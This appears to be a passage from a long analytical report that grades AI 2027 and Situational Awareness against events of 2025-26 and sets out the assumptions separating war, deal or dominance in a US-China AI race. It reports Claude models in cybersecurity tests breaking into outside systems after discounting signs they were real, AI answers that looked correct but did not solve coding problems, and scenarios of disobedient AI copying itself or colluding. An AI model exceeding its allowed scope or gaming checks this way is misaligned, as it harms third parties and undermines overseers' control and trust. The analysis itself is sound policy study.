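AI 2027 describes AI going from the full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, which begins 21 months after the scenario appeared and ends after 33. At 65% of the pace, this period would run from

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months to 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months

after April 2025, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly than before. At 75% of the pace, the same sum gives August 2027 to December 2028, before any such adjustment.

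The authors expected AI to progress more slowly than it does in the story, so a pace below 100% doesn't mean they were too optimistic about its speed. In the story, an AI that outperforms the best programmers arrives in March 2027, after 23 months. Someone whose median date was the middle of 2028 expected it to take 39 months, which is a pace of 59%. The authors' medians ranged from 2028 to 2030, so by this rough measure AI has moved at least as fast as most of them expected.

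Even so, they moved their predicted dates later during 2025. When they published the grading, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Eli Lifland's was the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later.

AI 2027 put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, an error that affects the scenario's politics. The graders thought the real lead was between zero and two months, and a reader replied that no company was clearly ahead, since each was best at something different. The plot concerns one company, one whistleblower and one committee, but with several American companies about level, no single committee could decide whether to slow down. The AI Futures Project's four-way race, in which OpenBrain's rivals are a month behind, is closer to the real position, though its author had another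 year of evidence.

### Other people's scorecards

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, found in autumn 2025 that progress was about one month behind the scenario and called its mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated". A commenter who described much the same facts pointed out that those predictions were for only about four months after AI 2027 came out, so a one-month delay meant progress was 20–25% slower than forecast. Some test scores were also still short of the predictions.

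Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts of a wider group of people with the results. It analyses an AI Digest survey that the AI Futures Project helped to write, so the survey is only partly independent. The respondents made some of the same mistakes as AI 2027. They expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also predicted only about half of the leading companies' combined revenue, which grew faster than almost anyone had expected.

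AI revenue was ahead of another forecast but well behind Leopold Aschenbrenner's. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares his rough projection of about $100 billion a year with the most generous estimate from March 2026, about $60 billion. Reports that spring put OpenAI's revenue at more than $25 billion and Anthropic's at $19–20 billion.

The scorecard left Aschenbrenner's larger claims open. He expected models to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In mid-2026, with 18 months left, the scorecard showed strong coding but no proof that AI could do research from start to finish without help. AI has done much more research since then, and the claim looks stronger now. It is still too early to judge his predictions of an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029, followed by a decisive advantage in the 2030s.

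### What governments have done

The predictions about governments are far fewer, and most of them are for 2027 or later.

| Prediction | Date in the forecast | Due by December 2026? | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China starts to nationalise its AI research (*AI 2027*) | Mid-2026 | Yes | Several large Chinese companies still build rival models |
| China steals the weights of the leading American model (*AI 2027*) | February 2027 | No | American agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying models through their answers |
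| Both countries move forces around Taiwan after the theft (*AI 2027*) | February 2027 | No | China is preparing ferries that could carry tanks, as it was before the AI race |
| New American export controls threaten to widen the gap in chips (*AI 2027*) | August 2027 | No | Washington relaxed one important control in December 2025 |
| China seeks an arms control treaty on AI (*AI 2027*) | August 2027 | No | China calls for cooperation on AI, but there is no treaty |
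| The American government takes charge of building AGI (*Situational Awareness*) | 2027–28 | No | A dispute over a contract and a voluntary accord, but no takeover |

Only the first prediction is due, and it seems to have been wrong, or at least early. In September 2026, American agencies named six separate Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, in a complaint about copying. If Beijing were merging its AI industry into one project, as the General Secretary does in the story, there should be fewer separate companies to name. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a government could secretly direct research or allocate chips without merging any companies.

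The story's dates may also need stretching. If governments react to what AI can do, and AI is moving at 75% of the predicted pace, then events that the story puts in July 2026, after 15 months, should come after

15 ÷ 0.75 = 20 months,

which is December 2026. By the same sum, the theft in February 2027 would come in about September 2027. This makes the forecast fairer to its authors but also harder to disprove, since anything that hasn't happened can be called late. And some of the causes of war run on their own calendar. China's claim to Taiwan doesn't wait for a test score.

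The complaint about copying is the closest event so far to the theft in AI 2027. The agencies accused the companies of deliberate and hostile "distillation" on a huge scale, according to a Reuters report quoted in Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Distillation means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on its answers. The copier can do this through accounts, without a spy inside the company. The resulting model behaves somewhat like the original, but the copier never gets the original's weights. Chinese spokeswoman Mao Ning said she hadn't read the reports and that China's progress came from self-reliance. She asked Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and to respect the understandings the two presidents had reached.

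Distillation lets the country that is behind catch up cheaply. If China can copy much of each American model soon after its release, it has less reason to risk a desperate theft or an attack. In an intelligence explosion, however, the company that built the best models might never release them, leaving no public answers to copy.

The evidence that China is preparing for an invasion of Taiwan is real but has little to do with AI. According to ABC's *Classified US intelligence warns of China's preparations for Taiwan invasion*, a classified American intelligence report from 2025 describes China rapidly expanding its fleet of commercial ferries and modifying them to carry tanks and take part in landings. Observers were already monitoring about 30 ferries in 2022, before most governments thought of AI as a race. If China does move against Taiwan in 2027, a forecast that predicted the move could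 still be wrong about the reason.

Export controls have loosened instead of tightening as they do in the story. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. In the story, new controls are one reason Chinese leaders feel time is running out. Selling chips to China weakens that motive but also shrinks the American lead.

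### A war that had nothing to do with the race

The largest war involving the United States since these forecasts appeared was with Iran. By 31 August 2026, it had lasted more than six months, and the two countries were exchanging strikes again after some weeks of relative calm (CNN, 2026). AI 2027's account of that year includes no such war, and Iran was not trying to build AGI.

Both sides used AI, though, and so did outside observers. MizarVision, a Chinese company, claims on its website to have located American weapons in the Middle East before the fighting and to have "exposed" how American carrier groups refuelled. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it uses satellite images and the signals that ships and aircraft broadcast, and doesn't disclose its sources or customers. The company is promoting its own product, but if its claims are even partly true, a private firm can now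 do what once took an intelligence agency.

The weaker side also had access to American AI. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had stopped a user linked to Iran who was using Claude to collect information about the US Navy. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes research into weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals and control systems, and a program that tracked naval positions from public data. In AI 2027, each country's AI works for that country unless it betrays it. In 2026, people on both sides could use the same American AI, and Anthropic found out who some of its customers were only after selling to them.

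American forces have also reportedly made mistakes with AI. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote a letter citing press reports that an AI targeting system had relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). The letter asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to the evidence, but it didn't establish what had gone wrong.

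### Break-ins by accident

In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal a model and a misaligned AI plots in secret. In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into real companies because cybersecurity tests had been set up wrongly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models attacked outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but the tests were connected to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems were real and carried on. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

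The written forecasts underplayed this kind of accident. The film *Artificial Escalation* came closer. In it, a hacking tool gets into a nuclear command system because its designers never made that impossible. If one of the systems that Claude entered had belonged to the Chinese armed forces, the Chinese government would have seen an intrusion by an American AI. An American company would have said it was a mistake, and the Chinese government would have had no easy way to check.

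### Deals inside America

AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness* both predict that Washington will take much greater control of AI companies as the technology becomes more dangerous. So far it has mostly bargained with them. Early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive a Friday deadline to loosen the safeguards on its AI for the Pentagon or risk losing a lucrative contract, CNN reported. The Pentagon was applying pressure as a very powerful customer, and it wanted fewer restrictions.

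On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with the President. In early December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Neither forecast has anything quite like this arrangement, which falls far short of the merged national project in AI 2027. Players in RAND's crisis exercises wanted help judging a claim that a company had reached AGI, and auditors who know what the companies have built could give a president that help. The accord is between American companies and their own government, so it gives China no assurance about how America would use a lead.

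A proposal from OpenAI departs further from the story. On 30 November its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. In AI 2027's race ending, OpenBrain's leaders tell the President that they see no reason to stop while they are winning.

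The contrast is limited, because OpenBrain's leaders said this when victory seemed months away, and Altman and Brockman have so far only made a suggestion. The companies also disagree about how to measure the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Measurement would be even harder in a deal with China. Inspectors can count chips in a building, as *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes, but to measure perplexity they would need access to the rival's best model and some way to know that it was the best.

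### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report written with AI led American forces to prepare to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen reported this for CNN on 18 September, citing four people familiar with the episode.

The incident began when an analyst in US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the error look like ordinary intelligence work.

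The military made plans to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the boarding. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own.

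One anonymous source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second claim is that person's opinion. China might have responded to a boarding by protesting or by seizing an American ship, and neither would necessarily have led to war. But the boarding party would have been armed, the region was already at war, and Chinese leaders would have known the accusation was false and might well have seen it as a pretext.

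The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. An official told the Spanish news agency Europa Press that the department would not discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged plans, and that it was committed to "rigorous verification" and the responsible use of new technology (*EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026). On the same day, President Trump barred journalists from CNN, MSNOW and Politico from the White House over what he called fake news, without saying whether this story was a reason. The senators who wrote about Minab also asked for an investigation of the aborted boarding.

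The official added that American forces assess hundreds of potential threats every day, which suggests how such errors could become routine. Suppose that they assess 300 a day, and that AI puts a serious mistake into one in 10,000 of these assessments without anyone noticing at first. The number of such mistakes in a year would be

300 × 365 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 11.

The error rate is invented, and most mistakes would not involve a nuclear power. But agencies plan to use AI far more. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), in April 2026 the CIA produced what may be the first intelligence report written with no human involvement, and its deputy director expects "AI co-workers" in all of its analysts' software within two years.

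The incident belongs with the stories about false alarms, above all the war of 2035 that P. W. Singer and August Cole wrote for the US Air Force, in which a Chinese computer model wrongly forecasts an American attack. It has little in common with AI 2027, because nobody was trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence and no coming shift in power made waiting dangerous. In Fearon's terms, the danger was misjudgement, not a commitment problem. The incident also differed from *Artificial Escalation*, because no second AI was reacting on the Chinese side and the officers had enough time to check, though they very nearly didn't.

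The race between America and China played an indirect part in the error, which was about a Chinese ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN report in which officials say that America must not fall behind in adopting AI in case it has to fight China. In January 2026 Hegseth had announced a strategy to remove "bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. Yet different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures, and they have no single standard for verifying AI output. Fear of losing to China is a reason to adopt AI before such a standard exists.

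Chinese analysts took the incident as an argument for cooperation. Shen Yi of Fudan University told the state-run Global Times that the two countries could set up ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises without sharing algorithms or military models. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) also quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who recommends the old practice of checking intelligence against several sources. That check would have been enough in this case, and the United States could have done it without China's help. Shen's proposal would have mattered if the officials had looked at the report an hour later, when American troops were already on the deck.

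## The assumptions that decide between war, deal and dominance

A false report about a ship could start a fight between the United States and China even if neither country were building superintelligence. A war over AI itself would require many more conditions. Forecasts, plans and models of such a war differ mainly on seven assumptions, and changing just one often changes the outcome.

### A lead of months becomes decisive

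Most of these works assume that a country which builds much more capable AI a few months before its rival can use that lead to gain enough power to impose terms, and that the rival can't then catch up. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination". *AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness* and MAIM all depend on a similar idea. Mazarr quotes MAIM's proponents comparing the only country with superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei writes more modestly of "robust military superiority", which might not be enough to dictate terms to a nuclear power.

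If a short lead isn't decisive, the country behind can afford to wait, and the rivalry goes on without a war over AI.

The most detailed attempt to test this assumption is an economic model from RAND, described in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026). It has a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they own. Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 combinations of values for quantities that nobody can yet measure well. According to Sytsma's summary, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, with the gap still growing, in 40–60% of runs. That percentage depends on the ranges of values Sytsma chose, so it isn't the probability of such an outcome in reality.

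The model gives less support to the idea that dominance arrives within months. When an intelligence explosion drove the gap, the median time to reach it was about ten years, and the fastest runs took three. If the two countries started with equal incomes, a hundredfold gap after ten years would mean that the leader pulled ahead each year by a factor of

100^(1/10) ≈ 1.6.

To do it in three years, the yearly factor would have to be about 4.6.

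A follower would still have to act early. Sytsma modelled a follower that tries to slow the leader's AI research and block its expansion once the leader's income is five times its own. This prevented dominance in over 90% of the runs in which the leader pulled ahead by accumulating hardware and capital, but in only 12% of those with an intelligence explosion. The model covers income, not military power, and assumes that AGI works reliably and can fully replace human labour.

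Jacob Stokes argues in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* that building AGI wouldn't automatically bring dominance. He describes five ways it could shift power between the United States and China: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and the political effects of the other four. To benefit, a country would have to apply its AGI to particular tasks and do them more cheaply than by other means, which might sometimes be unworkable. The first country to build AGI could also lose control of it and end up weaker than before.

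James Fearon makes a similar point about weapons in Perry World House's collection, published with RAND in September 2025. An AI might have a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories, make thousands of design decisions and teach an army to use it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in the best models would become military domination when energy, manufacturing and alliances matter too.

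The current gap between the two countries' models also looks small. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and then posted its weights for anyone to use. Moonshot says that it performs about as well as the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), though Moonshot is not a neutral judge. But catching up might become much harder in an intelligence explosion. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* points out that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so if one country progressed 100 times faster than normal, its ideas wouldn't leak out 100 times faster.

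The original post, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, tentatively considers another way the leader in AI might win, which is to outgrow everyone else economically without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Its rivals would then have no obvious moment at which to resist.

### The country behind can see this coming

The losing side can attack in time only if its leaders learn early enough that its rival's lead is about to become decisive, and believe it. MAIM and the second half of *AI 2027* both rely on these conditions being met. If the leaders don't find out, the other side probably wins quietly.

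Stokes doubts that Beijing is watching for AGI as closely as these works suggest. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but he thinks China's AI community, unlike Silicon Valley, doesn't treat it as the main goal and might never do so. Karl Mueller, in a chapter for Perry World House, adds that Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then copy it and use it better. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. In either case, China would have little reason to attack but a strong reason to spy.

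Leaders can also believe in a decisive lead that doesn't exist. Mueller thinks their beliefs about AGI will matter more to peace than how close anyone actually is to building it.

Views in the collection differ on when this danger would be greatest. Sarah Kreps thinks it would be greatest before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do. She compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten the dangerous period, provided each side could roughly judge the other's progress from published tests and the size of its training runs. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or a new sanction.

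Miles Brundage thinks the speed of the race is the danger. Companies already cut corners on safety, and a government that believed its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons might feel compelled to strike. He also fears a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated systems escalate before people understand what is happening. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which looks much too long given the progress made in 2026.

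Kreps's argument works for wars that start by mistake. If neither side is about to dominate, seeing this should calm both. But if one side is about to dominate, seeing that clearly gives its rival a stronger reason to attack. Stokes divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, one has it, and both have it. The motive for a preventive attack should be strongest in the second phase, when the country behind knows enough to be afraid and might still be able to stop its rival. Stokes warns that the phases could blur together, leaving both governments unsure which one they are in.

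### Force can stop the leader

An attack is worth considering only if it would delay the leader long enough to matter and the attacker would accept the consequences. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) assumes that sabotage would meet both conditions when it argues that any bid for sole control of superintelligence would provoke it. Critics at RAND doubt that assumption.

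Mueller lists many possible targets, including laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, the models themselves, researchers and investors. This helps the attacker, who needs only one weak point, while the defender has to protect them all. But the American industry is so large and varied that crippling all of it would be very difficult. China's AI industry is under more central control, and if Beijing gathered its chips at one site, as it does in *AI 2027*, an American attack would be easier.

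A country might try a cyberattack with even a 5% chance of slowing its rival if the attack costs almost nothing and nobody can trace it. The threat of retaliation in kind may also fail to deter a country that is losing the AI race. Mueller observes that such a country might gladly trade "its rook for an opponent's queen", giving up its own weaker AI industry to destroy a stronger one.

If force can't work, the country that is behind has to bargain, accept whatever terms it gets, or steal the technology. Stokes recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first.

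### Nuclear weapons still deter

One assumption is that a nuclear-armed country could still destroy some of its rival's cities, however good the rival's AI was, and that both governments know this. If so, the country behind in AI is much safer than *Situational Awareness* suggests, and a lead in AI isn't fully decisive. Nuclear weapons also discourage the country that is behind from bombing the leader's data centres, so in most stories of preventive war, it believes that its deterrent is about to fail.

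Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence won't fail, partly because there are so many ways to hide a weapon. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, America could put its missile submarines in Lake Superior, Russia in Lake Baikal and China in Qinghai Lake. Russia has responded to American missile defences by developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker country can win if it cares more about what is at stake, as China might about Taiwan.

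A paper on international security from OpenAI gives an example of how the balance might change. It imagines that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing technology improve ten times faster. By 2040 it would have advanced by

10 × 10 = 100 years

at the old rate, far beyond what navies plan for. Fearon would expect countries to respond with decoys and new hiding places, and over ten years they probably could. He accepts that such responses could start a dangerous arms race.

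Even if Fearon is right, his argument prevents a war only if the losing government accepts it, and frightened leaders might not.

### The leader can promise to leave others alone

A deal depends on the leader being able to make a verifiable commitment not to use its lead to take away its rival's independence. Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to China in *Situational Awareness* assumes that America could make such a commitment. The guarantee that emerged from Intelligence Rising and the exposed data centres in *AI 2040: Plan A* are both attempts to make one possible. Without a believable promise, the rival has to either fight or hope that the leader will leave it independent.

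Mueller is cautious about reassurance. He writes that reputations change slowly, and that foreigners tend to believe a government's actions when they conflict with its words. Rewards work best if they last only as long as both sides behave well. Leaving America's data centres open to attack would reassure China only if China thought it could do enough damage to them, which would be difficult because the industry is so large.

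Verification is also harder than it was for nuclear weapons. In the last chapter of Perry World House's collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart. Inspectors would have to see so much that they might discover industrial secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading countries and companies that would make military AI distinguishable, perhaps by running it on different hardware. This could help control drones, but it would do little to reassure a country that feared a general-purpose AI, which could design weapons while running on civilian chips.

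Brundage is more hopeful about counting chips. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so a company could show how it had used all but a small amount of its computing power, which would remain unexplained "dark compute".

Stokes reports that President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Nothing the two governments have announced would stop a country with a decisive lead from using that lead.

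### Each state acts as one with its firms

Most models treat "America" and "China" as single players, which assumes that companies race, stop or share their AI when their government tells them to. *Situational Awareness* has the American government take charge, and in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending the President merges OpenBrain's rivals into it. In the AI Futures Project's four-way race, which drops this assumption, several American companies push one another to release AI sooner.

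The evidence is against this assumption for the United States. Mueller expects American companies to resist costly protection for their data centres unless they are convinced they need it. Brundage noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Governments can take over companies in an emergency, but the US government has so far relied mostly on contracts and voluntary commitments.

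Without the assumption that the American president controls the AI companies, a deal may be harder to reach, because he can't promise Beijing that they will stop. But he also can't be sure of using their AI to dominate China. If Chinese leaders understood this, they would have less to fear from an American company's success.

### The AI obeys its owner

If superintelligence doesn't do what its owner wants, neither country wins the race by building it. *Situational Awareness* assumes that a safe lead would leave enough time to solve this problem, while *AI 2027*'s race ending assumes that nobody solves it. Bauschard points to a tension in the case for racing, since it is unclear why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh armies, factories and alliances.

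Brundage explains that obedience may be hard to achieve because it is getting harder to make sure an AI cares what people want, even as it gets easier to build one that knows. Some AI systems have already given answers to programming problems that looked right but did not solve them. But developers have kept control of the models they use every day, and the break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026 seemed more reckless than deliberately disobedient. None of this shows how a much more capable AI would behave.

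The political effect of AI disobedience depends on who knows about it. If both governments know, each has a selfish reason to slow down, and a deal becomes much easier. If only the lagging country is worried, it has an extra reason to attack. If nobody knows, the AI may determine the outcome.

### The works compared

The table simplifies what each work assumes. A dash means the ending doesn't depend on the assumption or the work doesn't address it. In RAND's pace model, each country chooses whether to accelerate, and in Root's model, each can sabotage the other.

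| Work | Short lead decisive | Rival sees it | Force can stop it | Nuclear weapons deter | Promise believable | State and firms united | AI obeys | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Yes | Yes | Not tried | Unclear | No | Mostly | No | AIs make a deal and kill almost everyone |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Yes | Yes | Not tried | Unclear | No | Yes | Only America's | Quiet American victory |
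| *Situational Awareness* | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes | Yes, given time | China accepts American terms |
| Four-way race | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | If an AI enforces it | No | Only one | A drone strike, then a deal |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Yes | Yes | Yes, by design | – | Yes, with inspections | Yes | Not at first | Deal |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not | – | Yes | Perhaps not | Standoff |
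| Mazarr | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | – | Not always | Long rivalry |
| Zweibelson's first story | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Doubtful | War that ruins both |
| *Artificial Escalation* | – | – | – | No, through error | – | – | It misjudges | Nuclear war |
| RAND's pace model | Partly | – | – | – | – | Yes | Not always | Restraint or a race |
| Root | In some versions | – | – | – | No | Yes | Not always | Mutual sabotage |

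Seven yes-or-no assumptions allow 128 combinations, so these works cover only a small part of what could happen. Nearly all the works assume that the rival sees the lead in time, although there is good reason to doubt this. The two stories that end in all-out war are also the two in which nuclear deterrence fails, once because of a missile shield and once because of a mistake.

### One story, seven changes

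In one invented scenario, an American company's AI begins to improve itself in March 2029, and China is six months behind. Chinese intelligence correctly reports that by August the United States will be able to find and disable nearly all of China's nuclear weapons. The President promises not to use this ability, but China can't verify the promise. The company works closely with the Pentagon, its AI does as it is told, and most of its chips are at three sites. In May Chinese missiles destroy all three sites, the United States strikes back, and the two countries go to war.

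Suppose the lead isn't decisive. The AI designs excellent sensors and interceptors, but America needs ten years to build them. China uses the time to build more submarines and a similar AI. Neither country launches its missiles, and the rivalry continues.

If America's lead is decisive but Chinese spies miss it, May passes without incident. In August the President tells Xi's successor what America can now do and what it wants. America wins without a war, and China's leaders learn about the last stage of the race only after they have lost.

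America might also win without a war if force couldn't stop it. With the company's chips spread over several hundred sites, an attack would provoke retaliation but cause little delay, so China would do best to accept the terms on offer, but it might refuse. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a country that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation.

If China's nuclear weapons would survive an American attack, its leaders have much less to fear. America grows richer and its army improves, but it still can't invade China or safely threaten the Chinese government. China also knows that bombing American data centres could lead to nuclear war, so it protests, spies and waits.

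With a believable promise, the scenario could end in a deal instead of a war. In this version, the two countries begin inspecting each other's chips in 2027, and each puts its newest data centres where the other can destroy them. In April 2029 Chinese inspectors confirm that the American AI is running under the agreed limits. China has accepted second place in return for security, and it can respond if America cheats.

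Separating the company from the government doesn't prevent the war. The President decides to accept Beijing's demand for a pause, but the company persuades a court to delay his order. Chinese leaders see that training is continuing and conclude that he was lying. The missiles arrive in May as before, although this time both governments wanted a deal.

Finally, suppose that the AI doesn't obey. If the company's engineers discover this in April and can prove it, stopping no longer means giving up a victory, so the President and the Chinese leadership can agree to shut down such projects. If the engineers don't discover it, China still attacks in May. By then the AI may have copied itself elsewhere and could be the only winner.

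In reality, several conditions would usually change together. Spreading the chips over more sites, for instance, would make an attack less useful but inspections harder.

### A war that starts for other reasons

In the invented story, China goes to war because of AI. A forum post, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, argues that China could well invade or blockade Taiwan before either government takes AGI seriously. China is modifying ferries, building barges for landing troops, and holding exercises that it could quickly turn into a blockade. Its leaders may also think their best chance will come before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country.

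At the time of the post, the prediction market Manifold gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Together these figures imply that if there was no invasion by the end of 2027, the chance of one in the next two years would be

(0.37 − 0.22) ÷ (1 − 0.22) ≈ 0.19,

or about 19%. The writer thought the 22% was a bit high and had bet against it. The figures are now old, and American intelligence agencies said in 2026 that China wasn't planning to invade in 2027. They were also for invasion only, and a blockade might be likelier. The writer accepts that the argument is weaker for anyone who is confident that superintelligence will come before 2030.

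A war over Taiwan would slow AI everywhere by cutting off chips. One estimate cited in the post is that other chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. Another is that world production of microprocessors could fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Even the milder estimate matters. If a country's compute would normally double every year, and it got no new chips for 20 months, it would end up with

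1 ÷ 2^(20/12) ≈ 0.31

of what it expected, or less than a third.

It is unclear who would gain. The United States relies heavily on Taiwan, but it already has more chips than China and would still have Intel's factories and TSMC's plant in Arizona. China would keep its own less advanced factories but lose imported and smuggled chips. The United States might therefore keep its lead, although China comes out ahead in *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*. A peace settlement could change this. If Washington still didn't think AGI was important, it might agree to loosen its export controls or give China access to TSMC's technology to end the fighting.

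Taiwan could also affect events before a war, but few of the AI scenarios give it any decisions to make. A commenter on the post points out that Taiwan had a secret nuclear programme until the late 1980s and now makes long-range cruise missiles. Another replies that reviving the programme would very probably cause the war it was meant to prevent.

The worst case for the AI race is that leaders realise how important AGI is while they are already fighting. The post predicts attacks on chip factories and data centres, secret government projects and little time for safety research, though enough sabotage on both sides might delay AGI considerably. A government that bombs its rival's data centres in peacetime has to accept the harm that a war would bring. Once the two are at war, it is already suffering much of that harm and can put little trust in the other side's promises. A war that began over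 Taiwan could become a war over AI, even if the lead in AI wasn't large enough to have started one.

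## Do these scenarios make war more likely?

A country that is losing the AI race has a reason to attack only if its leaders believe a rival is about to dominate them. Critics argue that stories about such a race help create this belief. In their account, writers portray a winner-take-all race, and officials who read about it begin to see the rival country as racing. The officials then speed up or prepare to strike, and the rival responds in kind.

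Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the risks of an actual race from those of talking about one. The risks they examined included careless development and a greater chance of conflict. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the story of a US–China race to superintelligence a "dangerous fiction" that could be self-fulfilling. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his conclusion that the story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They are more cautious themselves, and think that China isn't obviously racing but may feel compelled to if the story takes hold.

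Most of these critics are complaining about companies, lobbyists and politicians. *AI 2027* denies in a footnote that it was meant to be a self-fulfilling prophecy, and *Against racing to AGI* accepts that *AI 2027* predicted a race without endorsing it. But a forecast can encourage a race even if the people who wrote it dread one.

### What American officials have read

Rodriguez and Cox count Vice President JD Vance among the millions of readers of *AI 2027*, and Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

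The critics would predict this, but it is weak evidence that the scenario changed Vance's mind. American politicians had talked about beating China for years, and he at least treated a pause as an open question. What he took from the scenario matters more now that he belongs to the President's "Super Intelligence Force", which the Director of National Intelligence leads (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

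The scenario's lead author has used his access to officials to argue for slowing down. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a subcommittee that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing each other to superintelligence. His five-minute statement didn't mention China. He wanted the companies to disclose more and to cut the share of their compute used for AI research from about half to perhaps 10%.

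There is less public evidence about who in government read *Situational Awareness*. Five months after it appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The timing is consistent with the essay having influenced the recommendation, but the idea of a race was already well established in Washington.

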